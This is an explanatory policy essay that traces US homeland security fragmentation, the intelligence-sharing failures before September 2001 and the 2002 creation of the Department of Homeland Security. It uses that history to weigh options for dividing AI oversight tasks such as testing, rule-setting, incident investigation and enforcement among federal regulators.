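# What US homeland security reform suggests for dividing AI oversight among regulators

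## Fragmented government and the figure of 187 agencies

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States moved all or part of 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which opened on March 1, 2003. Many agencies with homeland security duties stayed outside it, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and coordination failures continued after the merger. Congress and the president now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). Hospitals, banks and airlines all use AI, and a different federal agency already supervises each field. Congress could leave AI oversight to these agencies, create a new one, or do both. The history of DHS offers more than two decades of evidence on which problems a merger can fix, although some of the lessons may not transfer because terrorism and AI are different problems.

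### How agencies get their powers

A federal agency may do only what the law allows. Congress creates agencies and assigns them tasks and powers by statute, and the president can give them further instructions by executive order, within the limits of the statutes. These tasks and powers make up an agency's mandate. Congress votes the funds separately, after the president submits a yearly budget request, so an agency can have a legal duty and very little money to carry it out. The president and Congress share supervision of the agencies. The president chooses the heads of departments, with the Senate's consent, and the White House budget office reviews their spending plans. House and Senate committees hold hearings, demand documents and rewrite the statutes. Most agencies are part of a department, such as Treasury or Justice, but others, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are outside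 any department.

These parts of government do not always act together. The Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, described how DHS was funded for the 2017 fiscal year. The Obama administration requested $47.3 billion. Committees in both chambers approved bills, but neither bill reached the floor, and three successive stopgap laws funded the department at roughly the previous year's rate. In March 2017 the new Trump administration asked for $3 billion more, partly for a border wall. The final act provided $49.3 billion and became law in May, seven months into the fiscal year. Stopgap funding follows the previous year's pattern, so an agency with a new task tends to wait for the money to do it.

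A single problem can fall to many agencies mainly because Congress writes mandates one statute at a time, usually in response to the problem of the day. *The Department of Homeland Security* (Bush, 2002), the White House proposal for the new department, gave the example of a ship entering an American port. The Customs Service had authority over the goods aboard, the Immigration and Naturalization Service over the people, the Coast Guard over the ship while it was at sea, and the Department of Agriculture over certain cargoes. A Coast Guard crew that found illegal immigrants on board had to rely on the immigration service to keep them out of the country.

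The proposal's other striking case was potassium iodide, a drug that helps to prevent thyroid cancer after exposure to radiation if people take it within hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled distribution within ten miles of a nuclear power plant, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handled it beyond ten miles, and the Department of Energy handled it near nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Health and Human Services held the national stockpile. The White House was arguing for a merger and picked cases in which divided authority looks dangerous. Still, the ten-mile line came from an agency whose main job was licensing reactors, and nobody had designed it for distributing medicine.

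Congress is divided in a similar way. A chart in the proposal showed about two dozen full committees with responsibility for part of homeland security, and many more subcommittees under them. Each could write laws or approve funding for only some of the agencies.

### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

The standard terms for these conditions come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for analysts and policymakers, defines fragmentation as more than one federal agency, or more than one organization within an agency, working in the same broad area of national need, with opportunities to improve the service. Overlap means that several agencies or programs have similar goals, carry out similar activities or serve similar people. Duplication, the narrowest term, means that two or more agencies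 do the same thing or provide the same service to the same people.

GAO's short summary of the guide drops the condition about opportunities to improve and defines fragmentation as more than one agency in the same broad area. This definition is easier to reason with because it describes an arrangement and leaves open whether the arrangement does any harm.

None of the three terms covers the opposite problem of a gap, which is a risk that no agency has the duty or the power to address. A government can have fragmentation and gaps at once, since a dozen agencies may each be responsible for part of a problem while no agency is responsible for another part.

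The White House's 2002 examples fit these headings fairly well. The arriving ship is a case of fragmentation with rather little duplication, because inspecting goods and inspecting people are different tasks. Public warnings after a chemical or biological attack are a case of overlap, since the proposal named a dozen federal bodies, from FEMA to the Postal Service, that might all have addressed the public about the same event. Chemical plants came closer to a gap. Nearly five million Americans lived within five miles of the most hazardous plants, and no agency's core mission was to protect those plants from attack. Agencies could still have had some power over them, which matters when deciding whether to create a new agency or enlarge the mandate of an existing one.

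GAO does not treat fragmentation as a fault in itself. Several agencies may belong in one area because the work is complex or very large, and GAO defines its terms without judging causes or results. Eight agencies oversaw the safety of consumer products in 2014, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Food and Drug Administration, the Coast Guard and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The public would probably gain little if one office oversaw boats, medicines and radioactive materials. Overlap can also be useful, since a second agency may catch what the first one misses, though how often it does so depends on how agencies fail.

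When fragmentation causes harm, the government can respond in several ways. It can consolidate, which means moving several agencies, or their tasks, under one head, as it did with DHS. An agency inside DHS, such as FEMA, is called a component. A milder step is to name a lead agency, which directs the others on one task while all of them keep their own mandates. An even milder step is to appoint a coordinator, an official or office that tries to align agencies without commanding them or controlling their budgets.

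Fragmentation can persist after consolidation, because offices within one department can divide a task as badly as separate departments do. In 2019, sixteen years after DHS opened, GAO was still urging it to write a strategy for its fragmented chemical defense programs. GAO also advised the agencies that coordinate federal research on quantum computing and synthetic biology to agree on who does what. Both technologies were new and had uses in many fields, and neither clearly belonged to one department.

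### Where the figure of 187 comes from

An online encyclopedia article repeats the claim that US homeland security involves 187 federal agencies and departments, citing a 2010 chart by Homeland Security Research Corporation (HSRC), a company that sells market reports. Its customers are mostly firms that want government contracts. HSRC's *U.S. Federal Homeland Security Market 2011-2014* (2010) cost from $2,450 and split the market into more than 350 sub-markets. A finely divided list suits these customers because a maker of baggage scanners, for example, wants to know about every office that might buy one. The number may still be correct, but it is probably closer to a count of possible buyers than to a count of bodies with authority over anything.

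The total also covers homeland defense, the military's side of the work, as well as homeland security. It includes the National Guard, the Civil Air Patrol and the intelligence agencies. Components of DHS such as FEMA, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Transportation Security Administration appear as separate items, even though they had answered to a single secretary since 2003.

The figure of 187 is at most a generous estimate of how many bodies had a part in homeland security after the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). HSRC drew its chart seven years after the merger, and the count includes three agencies that did not exist before it. According to the department's *History*, DHS formed Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement from parts of the old customs and immigration services, and Citizenship and Immigration Services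 from another part of the old immigration service. The figure is therefore not the number of agencies that went into DHS or the number that shared the work before 2002.

### The official counts

Even the figure of 22 agencies that went into DHS is less reliable than it looks. The Congressional Research Service wrote of components "pulled from 22 different government agencies", which is more careful than saying that 22 agencies merged. The White House proposal of June 2002 had a table with 22 rows, including the Coast Guard, with 43,639 positions, and a center for simulating infrastructure failures, with two. Another row, for a center to analyze biological weapons defense, was labeled "New" and had no staff. The list changed somewhat before the department opened, but the number stayed at 22.

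The Bush administration gave a rounder number, about a hundred, for the wider group of agencies with some homeland security role, but its statements differed on whether that was a maximum or a minimum and on what was being counted. In a televised address that June, Bush (2002) spoke of "as many as a hundred different government agencies", which made a hundred the maximum. Two documents made it the minimum. The written proposal referred to "more than 100 different government organizations", and the message to Congress, reprinted in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Bush, 2002), referred to more than 100 "entities of the Federal Government".

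The proposal included a chart of the bodies involved before the reorganization, with roughly 150 boxes. Some boxes represent whole departments, while others represent the White House Counsel, the police of the National Park Service, and the State Department's Canada Desk. One box is labeled "94 U.S. Attorneys". A reader of the chart could get about 240 bodies by counting each of those 94 offices separately, or twelve by counting only Cabinet departments.

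Counting by funding gives yet another total. In January 2013 the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Homeland Security* listed every federal body with its own homeland security funding and found 30 besides DHS. DHS received about 52 percent of the money and the Defense Department about 26 percent. The list also included the Smithsonian Institution, with $97 million for 2012, and the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, with $11 million, presumably for guarding their buildings and visitors. The Justice Department, including the FBI, was a single entry. This total of 31 and HSRC's 187 are counts of nearly the same government, made only two or three years apart.

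The number is much larger if it includes states, counties and towns. The Department of Homeland Security's *Department Subcomponents and Agencies* put it at more than 87,000 jurisdictions.

Two terms here are loosely defined, and the first is "agency". David Lewis and Jennifer Selin of Vanderbilt University compiled an official sourcebook on the executive branch and concluded that "there is no authoritative list of government agencies", according to Government Executive's *How Big is Government?* (2013). Official lists differ. The sourcebook's appendix has 115 agencies, while the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned regulations covered 60 in 2015, by the tally in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Nobody Knows How Many Federal Agencies Exist*. The institute campaigns against regulation, but it was quoting the government's own lists. The longest, on the Federal Register's website,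 had 438 agencies when the institute's *Agency Overload* cited it.

The other loose term is "homeland security". More than ten years after the attacks, the Congressional Research Service found that the government still had no single definition of it. Of seven strategy documents, five treated natural disasters as part of homeland security, and only three mentioned border security and immigration in their definitions.

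GAO had the same difficulty with a less contentious subject, federal programs for science and mathematics education. In 2012 it counted 209 programs in 13 agencies. A year later, a White House committee used a different definition and counted 252 programs in 11 agencies. A large total is therefore poor evidence that a government is badly organized. To judge that, one needs to know which agencies have power over the same thing and whether anything important has been left to no agency.

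### The tasks of AI oversight

This applies even more to AI. Almost every federal agency now has some contact with it, so a count of "AI agencies" would soon include nearly all of them. Dividing the work by task is more useful.

One task is testing, which means running a model before or after its release to find out what it can do and how it fails. Testers might check whether a model will help a user break into a computer network or make a dangerous pathogen. They need access to the model, computing power and scarce technical staff, but not necessarily the power to punish. Setting rules means deciding what developers and users must do, such as which tests to run or which failures to report. In the United States, an agency can bind private companies only if a statute lets it. Investigating incidents means establishing what happened when something went wrong, and investigators need the power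 to demand records. Enforcement means making developers and users comply with the rules, through fines, recalls, court cases or orders to stop.

One agency can do all of this, or several can share the work. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces safety rules, while the separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not require them. This separation allows investigators to criticize the regulator.

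Much of the work on AI could go to sector regulators, agencies that each regulate one field, including the AI in it. The Food and Drug Administration knows how to judge a device that reads X-rays, and banking regulators know how to examine a formula for granting loans. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time (laws and orders define them differently), are harder to oversee this way. The same model can summarize a patient's history, screen a loan application and write software for a power company. Three regulators may then each examine a small part of its behavior, and a danger in the model itself, such as its usefulness to someone building a weapon, may fall outside the mandate of all three.

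One response is a layered design, in which a single body oversees frontier models and sector regulators oversee their uses. Another is to rely on the sector regulators with a coordinator above them, and a third is to consolidate oversight. States complicate all three, because they can pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them (preemption). Any of these plans has to settle who should do the testing, rule-writing, investigating and enforcing, and whether each body would have the mandate and money for its role.

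## Before September 2001: lead agencies and missed warnings

In the 1990s, agencies in at least four departments, and two more outside any department, shared the work of keeping terrorists out of the United States and responding if they attacked.

| Agency | Department | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Customs Service | Treasury | Inspecting goods at ports of entry |
| Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) | Justice | Inspecting travelers, patrolling land borders, deporting people |
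| Coast Guard | Transportation | Policing ships and coastal waters |
| Consular officers | State | Issuing visas |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Transportation | Setting and enforcing rules for air safety and security |
| FEMA | None | Disaster relief |
| FBI | Justice | Investigating terrorism, domestic intelligence |
| CIA | None | Foreign intelligence |

According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, very little of federal law enforcement worked on terrorism before the attacks, apart from one portion of the FBI. The INS focused mostly on illegal crossings from Mexico, as Congress wanted. By 1999 Congress required one Border Patrol agent for every quarter mile of the Mexican border, while the Canadian border had one for every 13.25 miles. Immigration inspectors checked arriving passengers against an automated watchlist, but told the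 Commission they had not known they were looking partly for terrorists. Customs inspectors worked beside them for a different department, and the two groups sometimes cooperated.

The FAA had to both regulate and promote the airlines. It feared bombs more than hijackings because there had been no domestic hijacking for a decade. Airlines and airports carried out the FAA's security rules, and the airlines pressed to keep the cost down.

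The FBI let its 56 field offices set their own priorities and judged them largely by arrests and convictions, which long intelligence investigations might never produce. In 2000 it had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism. The CIA had no police powers or internal security role by law. Its director was also the nominal head of all the intelligence agencies, but those in the Defense Department accounted for about 80 percent of the spending, and he could not move their money.

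### Lead agencies and a coordinator without command

In June 1995, three months after a cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and two months after the Oklahoma City bombing, President Clinton issued a classified directive on which agencies should lead the response to terrorism. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-39* (1995), known as PDD-39, mostly confirmed existing arrangements. The State Department led the response to incidents abroad, and the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, led it at home. FEMA dealt with the consequences of an attack, in support of Justice, until the Attorney General handed it the lead. During a hijacking, the FAA coordinated any law enforcement that affected the safety of the people on board. A hijacking that ended in mass casualties could therefore have had three agencies in charge, one after another.

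Senior officials from the main agencies met in a Coordinating Sub-Group, which the National Security Council staff chaired. The group reviewed crises and could recommend deployments, but it had no authority to direct anyone. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, told Clinton in a covering memo that the FBI and the Treasury had fought over membership. The Treasury, which ran Customs and the Secret Service, wanted a permanent seat. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, thought this would make it unclear who managed domestic incidents, and the Treasury was promised only invitations when its expertise was relevant. The FBI also wanted to remove the group's coordinating role in domestic incidents, but it dropped that objection once the text made clear that the group would not make decisions or direct agencies.

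Clinton went further with *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-62* (1998), or PDD-62. It divided counterterrorism into ten programs, most with a lead agency. For example, Justice led on keeping foreign terrorists out of the country, the CIA on disrupting terrorist groups abroad, and Transportation on transport security. Clinton also made Richard Clarke, a veteran civil servant, the first national coordinator for counterterrorism. Clarke chaired the interagency groups and attended cabinet-level meetings on his subjects. But the directive stated twice that the coordinator would not direct agencies, and he could only advise on budgets. The 9/11 Commission traced the limiting language to concerns among officials, especially Attorney General Janet Reno.

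In a companion directive on infrastructure, the White House made the Treasury the lead agency for banks, the Environmental Protection Agency for water supply, the Energy Department for electric power and the Commerce Department for information and communications. Clarke coordinated these agencies too.

Clinton's directives also covered information sharing. PDD-39 made the heads of the CIA and the FBI personally responsible for "maximum cooperation" on terrorism, as far as the law allowed. PDD-62 directed the State Department, the FBI, the INS and the CIA to make sure information about dangerous visa applicants, including their aliases, reached the right people in time to keep the applicants out.

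### What auditors found before the attacks

GAO examined this system repeatedly. Its *Combating Terrorism* (1997) reported that more than 40 federal agencies were involved. In a 1999 report, GAO found that the agencies had not fully carried out the joint exercises that Clinton had ordered in 1995, so they had never practiced some of the more complex transfers of command. The FBI's field exercises gave its tactical units good practice but generally did not test its ability to lead other agencies. The agencies adopted a joint plan for carrying out PDD-39 only in early 2001, more than five years after Clinton signed the directive, according to Government Executive's *Agencies adopt plan to fight domestic terrorism* (2001).

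GAO gave its most detailed criticism in testimony to two House subcommittees that April. In *Combating Terrorism*, Decker (2001) pointed out that at least two top officials were responsible for combating terrorism, and that both had other large duties. Clarke held the title of coordinator, but the Attorney General had led the work on a national strategy. Her five-year plan tracked what agencies did without defining the result they were supposed to reach. The White House budget office reported the agencies' spending each year, but GAO saw no evidence that anyone used the reports to set priorities or find duplication. State and local emergency crews faced so many similar federal programs that they were confused about where to turn.

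GAO's last report before the attacks, *Combating Terrorism* (2001), was already due for release when they happened, and it came out on September 20. It recommended that the president put one official in the Executive Office of the President in charge of overall leadership and coordination, with enough time, authority and resources for the job. GAO wanted a stronger coordinator and did not propose a merger. Much of the report's evidence concerned preparation for a chemical, biological or nuclear attack and how well agencies would work together afterward, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would have found a small group of plotters beforehand.

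### Three commissions, two answers

Congress had also asked outside commissions for advice, and two of them disagreed about who should lead. In January 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission, chaired by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, recommended creating a National Homeland Security Agency with a head of cabinet rank. The agency would have covered domestic terrorism, border and maritime security, disaster relief and infrastructure protection. A House bill based on the proposal would have built the agency around an enlarged FEMA.

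The Gilmore Panel, led by Governor James Gilmore of Virginia, had reported a month earlier. It preferred a National Office for Combating Terrorism in the Executive Office of the President. This office would have handled terrorism at home and abroad, but not the rest of homeland security.

The Bremer commission, led by the diplomat Paul Bremer, reported in 2000 and took no part in this argument. Decker left it out of his comparison because it was mainly about international terrorism. Its best-known proposals concerned the powers of existing agencies. It wanted the CIA to have more freedom to recruit informants with violent pasts, and the FBI to have clearer rules for opening terrorism investigations.

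Decker set out the advantages and drawbacks of each location. A White House official could rise above the interests of any one agency and would be close enough to the president to settle disputes, but might interfere in agencies' operations or get between the president and the cabinet. The head of a lead agency would have a clear chain of command and perhaps better access to the president than a mid-level White House aide. But that agency would have other work to distract it, and other agencies might see its decisions as self-serving.

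The two commissions also disagreed about what the new body should cover, which may have mattered more than where it was located. The Hart-Rudman agency would have combined border security and disaster relief but excluded foreign intelligence. The Gilmore office would have covered the counterterrorism work of both the CIA and the FBI without running either agency. Which design was better therefore depends on where the system was failing, and the best-documented failure involves two of the hijackers.

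### The search for al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar

In January 2000 the CIA watched Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of the terrorist group al-Qaeda, meet Nawaf al-Hazmi and other associates in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. The CIA knew al-Mihdhar's name and that he had a US visa. The group flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost track of them. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms*, al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on January 15 and moved to San Diego about two weeks later.

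The CIA had not told the FBI about the visa or put Mihdhar on TIPOFF, the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists. In March the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, received a cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Several people opened it, but none of them acted. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, this was partly because officers in the unit did not follow a case from beginning to end as FBI agents did, and the officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved on to other work.

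Mihdhar left the country in June 2000. The next chance to look for him came in January 2001, during the investigation of the bombing of the USS Cole, a Navy destroyer, in Yemen. An informant shared by the CIA and FBI looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and recognized a man who had helped direct the bombing. This tied Mihdhar to a known killer of Americans, but the CIA neither resumed its search nor told the FBI. The 9/11 Commission found no ill will behind the failure to tell the FBI. The informant spoke almost no English, the CIA officer usually did not translate for his FBI colleague, and the identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the colleague could not see.

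On June 11, 2001, analysts from both agencies met FBI agents in New York working on the Cole case. An FBI analyst showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur. She also had intercepts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, but they carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them and he did not volunteer the information. He later said he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

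An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA made the connection after a colleague asked her to reread the old cables in her free time. On August 21 she found the one about Hazmi's flight. The next day the INS confirmed that Mihdhar had entered the country in July and that it had no record of Hazmi leaving. Both men were already in the country when their names went onto TIPOFF on August 24.

The FBI then had to find them. Headquarters sent its request to New York on August 28 and marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the Cole agents wanted to join the search, but the analyst at headquarters told him he could not, because he worked on criminal cases and this was an intelligence case. She was applying what FBI staff called "the wall". Attorney General Reno's 1995 procedures regulated how intelligence could be shared with criminal prosecutors, but many in the FBI came to believe, wrongly,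 that criminal investigators could receive none at all. The agent wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die". The Commission judged that he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, using all the information available.

The job went instead to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local databases and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles.

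The Commission believed that a larger and different search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, though investigators would also have needed luck. The authorities could have held both for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and their detention alone might have derailed the plot. The Commission was cautious about what might have happened, but there is much firmer evidence that the agencies failed to pass on what they knew.

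### Twelve names and sixty thousand

Being listed on TIPOFF did little to stop someone already in the country from boarding a plane, because the FAA kept its own list of people whom airlines should refuse to carry. On September 11, the FAA's list had twelve names, while TIPOFF had about 60,000. One of the twelve was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organized the attacks but was not one of the hijackers.

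The two lists had somewhat different purposes and did not need to match. The FAA told airlines to refuse people who posed a direct threat to aviation, while TIPOFF helped officials decide on visas and entry. But even a narrow reading of "direct threat" hardly explains a ratio of 5,000 to one. In 1997, a commission under Vice President Al Gore had called on the FBI and CIA to supply names for screening passengers. The FAA had access to some TIPOFF data but, according to the 9/11 Commission, apparently found it too difficult to use. The longtime head of the FAA's aviation security division testified that he first heard of TIPOFF at a Commission hearing in January 2004.

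### Which failures a merger could have fixed

The CIA withheld information when it failed to pass on Mihdhar's name, although nobody seems to have done so to harm the other agency. PDD-62 had already given this task to the CIA, the FBI, the INS and the State Department, so there was no gap in responsibility. Merging border and disaster agencies would not have helped much, because the border system could already act on a name once it had one. By 1998, officials had used the watchlist to turn away 97 suspected terrorists at ports of entry, and in August 2001 the INS answered the FBI's questions within about a day. The delay was in the CIA and the FBI, which the 2003 merger left outside the new department.

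The dispute over the Cole agent is harder still to blame on fragmented government, since it took place inside the FBI. Everyone involved answered to the same director, yet they kept information from one another because they misunderstood the rules. The FBI and the INS, both in the Justice Department, had also clashed over the use of classified evidence in deportation cases. A single head over several offices has the power to correct such mistakes, but has to know about them first. The Commission found no sign that anyone senior in the FBI or the CIA heard about the search for Mihdhar.

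The Commission's broadest criticism was that no one was looking for "a foreign threat to domestic targets". Foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks overseas, it wrote, while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. The NSA, for instance, did not seek warrants to collect communications between people in the United States and people abroad, because it regarded that as the FBI's job. The FBI formally had both the duty and the power to investigate foreign terrorists inside the country, but it did not carry out this mandate fully. A new agency with the same mandate might have given the task more attention, or it might have added another jurisdictional boundary for cases to straddle.

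A clearer gap was that nobody below the president could order the agencies to act together. In July 2001 Clarke arranged a briefing on the terrorist threat for the INS, Customs, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the FAA. Those present recalled being told not to pass the information on, although a White House official remembered being less strict. The INS representative asked for a summary to send to field offices and never got one. No one asked the agencies what they planned to do. A single secretary over all of them could have demanded a plan, which Clarke had no power to do. This is probably the best argument from 2001 for a merger, though a coordinator with authority over plans and budgets, as GAO wanted, might have done the same.

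The FAA's no-fly list and the State Department's TIPOFF list both named dangerous travelers, but the no-fly list was smaller and included almost no names from TIPOFF. The two agencies' work overlapped, and available information went unused. Merging only the border and disaster agencies would have changed little, because neither list belonged to them. If the merger had also included aviation security, one official could have ordered airlines and border inspectors to work from the same names, but the president could have ordered this without moving any agency.

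A merger was better suited to fixing the overlap that GAO found in disaster preparedness. Under PDD-62, the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency all helped train local emergency crews, while the Justice Department supplied equipment and the Department of Health and Human Services organized medical teams. Merging these programs could have given a fire chief one federal office to call. Customs and immigration inspectors at the same airport could also have shared training and instructions under one head. These problems were real, but they did not cause the nineteen-month delay in adding Mihdhar's name to the watchlist.

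## 2001 to 2002: from a White House coordinator to a new department

On October 8, 2001, President Bush created an Office of Homeland Security in the Executive Office of the President by signing *Executive Order 13228* (Bush, 2001). Tom Ridge, who had been governor of Pennsylvania, became its head the same day. The order told the office to develop a national strategy against terrorism and coordinate the agencies that would carry it out. GAO had called for a leader to do this work in September, but said the leader would need enough authority and resources for the job.

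Ridge had little formal power. *Legislating Civil Service Reform* (Brook, King and colleagues, 2006), which draws on interviews with the people who later drafted the law on the new department, reports that he could not command many of the agencies he was supposed to coordinate and did not control their budgets. No statute defined his post, and the Senate had not confirmed him. CBS News reported that the White House also refused to let him testify before Congress, on the grounds that presidential advisers traditionally do not. Congress therefore had nobody to question about the government's efforts as a whole.

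Critics said from the start that the job was too weak, and within days Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to strengthen it. In *The First Line of Ridge's Defense*, a March 2002 Brookings Institution commentary, Daalder and Destler (2002) argued that the critics had so far been wrong. Ridge had hired more than 80 people, drafted a budget with clear priorities, negotiated border arrangements with Canada and Mexico, and announced a national alert system. In their view, closeness to the president could count for more in Washington than a statute and a budget. But they warned that Ridge was about to lose on his most important proposal.

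### The failed border agency

In December 2001 Ridge's office circulated a plan for a single border agency to manage the entry and exit of all people, goods and vehicles. It would have combined Customs, the Coast Guard, the agricultural quarantine inspectors and the part of the INS that enforced immigration law. Bruce Lawlor, a member of Ridge's staff, told Brook and colleagues that some crossings in the southwest had two highway lanes, one run by Customs and the other by the INS, with completely separate rules.

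Every department that stood to lose an agency resisted. Government Executive's *Border agency overhaul proves tricky for Bush team* (2002) described how the plan shrank. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta did not want to give up the Coast Guard, which brought his department $400 million a year from the Pentagon. The Coast Guard's commandant also opposed the move. Ridge could not get agreement, so he gave department heads until March to make their own proposal. They recommended merging only the INS and Customs and placing the merged agency in the Justice Department. According to Voice of America, the White House spokesman confirmed that Ridge would not control a merged agency.

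Even the smaller plan met opposition in Congress, where the tax-writing committees would have lost their authority over Customs. The INS had just embarrassed the administration by sending out student visa approvals for two of the hijackers six months after the attacks, and one senator objected to burdening Customs with the INS's problems. Lawlor recalled that the cabinet secretaries "almost went into revolt" when they discussed border consolidation in front of the president, and that this ended the matter.

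Ridge had the president's confidence and an office in the White House, but he could not move a single agency against its department's wishes. Daalder and Destler had argued that Bush could settle the dispute by backing the original plan. Bush had not done so by March, so the failure is evidence about his priorities as well as the weakness of coordinators.

### Why the White House changed its mind

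The administration at first opposed a department for several reasons. Vice President Dick Cheney dismissed the idea as a "big government" approach. Officials also argued that Ridge already had the authority he needed because he met the president three or more times a day. The Wilson Center recounted that the budget director, Mitch Daniels, said "a committee of 535 people" would run the war on terrorism if Ridge had to answer to Congress. Unlike an adviser, a department would have required the president to share control with Congress.

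Lieberman chaired the Senate committee that handled government organization. In May 2002 he introduced a bill to create a cabinet department and a separate White House office for combating terrorism. The bill combined the main ideas of the Hart-Rudman Commission and the Gilmore Panel. Democrats controlled the Senate, and congressional elections were six months away. Light writes in *The Homeland Security Hash*, a critical history of the merger, that the White House felt it could not let Senate Democrats lead on homeland security and had decided by early spring to design its own merger.

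Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, gave the task to five aides who called themselves the G-5: Lawlor, Richard Falkenrath, Joel Kaplan, Mark Everson and Brad Berenson. They met in the emergency bunker under the White House, supervised by a group of senior officials that included Card and Daniels. Cabinet secretaries, agency heads and congressional leaders did not know about the work. Kaplan said the secrecy allowed free discussion, and that opponents would have picked the plan apart if it had come out in stages. The failure of the border plan gave the group good reason to think so.

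The G-5 started with the agencies in the Senate bill and looked for others to add. By Light's account, the group considered the FBI, the National Guard, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FAA. Falkenrath chose Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear research laboratory, by phoning a friend to ask which laboratory might fit. Cheney asked for more on biological terrorism, and the plan gained a fourth division, for science and technology.

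Bush told his cabinet about the plan for a new department on the morning of June 6, 2002, and told the country that evening. The same day, FBI agent Coleen Rowley testified to the Senate that her superiors had blocked an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student, shortly before the attacks. The announcement pushed her testimony out of the headlines, but that alone does not prove the White House chose the date for that reason.

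Because the G-5 had worked in secret, its plan had gaps. When Falkenrath met congressional staff, each of them raised something the group had not considered. The plan also left out a policy planning office and a chief intelligence officer, and the department did not get either until 2005. The group had prepared fact sheets but no bill, and the Speaker of the House wanted legislative language within days. The drafters produced 38 pages and sent them to Congress on June 18.

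### The Homeland Security Act in Congress

The Republican-controlled House moved quickly. Its leaders sent the bill to a dozen committees at once, and a nine-member select committee combined the results. The House passed the bill on July 26 by 295 votes to 132.

The Senate debated the homeland security bill on twelve days in September and then stopped. By then the main dispute was about the rights of the department's staff. A 68-word passage in the administration's bill allowed the new secretary and the director of the federal personnel office to set up a new personnel system "notwithstanding" the part of federal law that governs the civil service. Falkenrath admitted that the drafters did not know everything this word would override. Within two days, unions pointed out that the same part of the law protected whistleblowers.

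The administration argued that the department could not work with the rules it would inherit. Its agencies had 77 collective bargaining agreements with 17 unions and used eight payroll systems. Officials said managers needed to move people quickly in an emergency, and gave the hypothetical example of a drunken border guard whom nobody could easily fire. The unions saw this as an attempt to break them. Bush had already revoked Clinton-era agreements on cooperation with unions and removed organizing rights from some Justice Department staff on national security grounds.

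Each side blamed the other for the delay. Between August and the November election, Bush criticized the Senate or "special interests" over the bill in more than three dozen public statements. A lobbyist for one of the unions said Republicans had voted down about six Democratic attempts to end debate. She and Berenson agreed that a compromise had been possible, but each thought the other side had stopped wanting one as the election approached.

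Two incumbent Democratic senators lost in campaigns where the bill was a prominent issue, and Republicans won control of the Senate. Congress then finished work on the bill within three weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* records that the House adopted a compromise version on November 13. The Senate passed it on November 19, by 90 to 9 according to Deseret News (2026). The House accepted the Senate's text on November 22, and Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002.

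Bush largely got what he wanted. The secretary received broad power to hire, fire, pay and manage staff, according to Nextgov's *Rethinking management* (2002). Brook and colleagues judged that secrecy and general wording helped the law pass but only postponed the argument. The unions and the administration later fought over the details in lawsuits and as the regulations were written.

### What moved and what stayed out

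The act moved about 170,000 employees into the department. Most of the border and transport agencies went into one large division, while the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the immigration service's citizenship work stayed outside it. The origins and destinations below come from two Congressional Research Service reports, *Department of Homeland Security* (2002) and a later one on the border agencies, and from Light.

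| Agency or program | Moved from | Place in DHS |
|---|---|---|
| Customs Service | Treasury | Border and Transportation Security |
| INS: enforcement | Justice | Border and Transportation Security |
| INS: citizenship and immigration services | Justice | Separate bureau |
| Transportation Security Administration | Transportation | Border and Transportation Security |
| Agricultural border inspectors | Agriculture | Border and Transportation Security |
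| Office for Domestic Preparedness | Justice | Border and Transportation Security |
| Federal Protective Service | General Services Administration | Border and Transportation Security |
| Federal Law Enforcement Training Center | Treasury | Border and Transportation Security |
| Coast Guard | Transportation | Separate agency |
| Secret Service | Treasury | Separate agency |
| FEMA | None (independent) | Emergency Preparedness and Response |
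| Plum Island Animal Disease Center | Agriculture | Science and Technology |

The FBI, the CIA and most public health work stayed outside the new department. The act made preventing terrorist attacks the department's first duty, but left the investigation and prosecution of terrorism with the FBI. In intelligence, the department had only an analytical and advisory role, on the reasoning that it could study and act on what other agencies collected without taking them over. This depended on the FBI and the CIA passing information on, which they had failed to do in 2001. The Washington Post's 2005 inquiry, quoted by OODA Loop, concluded that the department was "to some extent" set up to fail, partly because it lacked the powers of the FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon.

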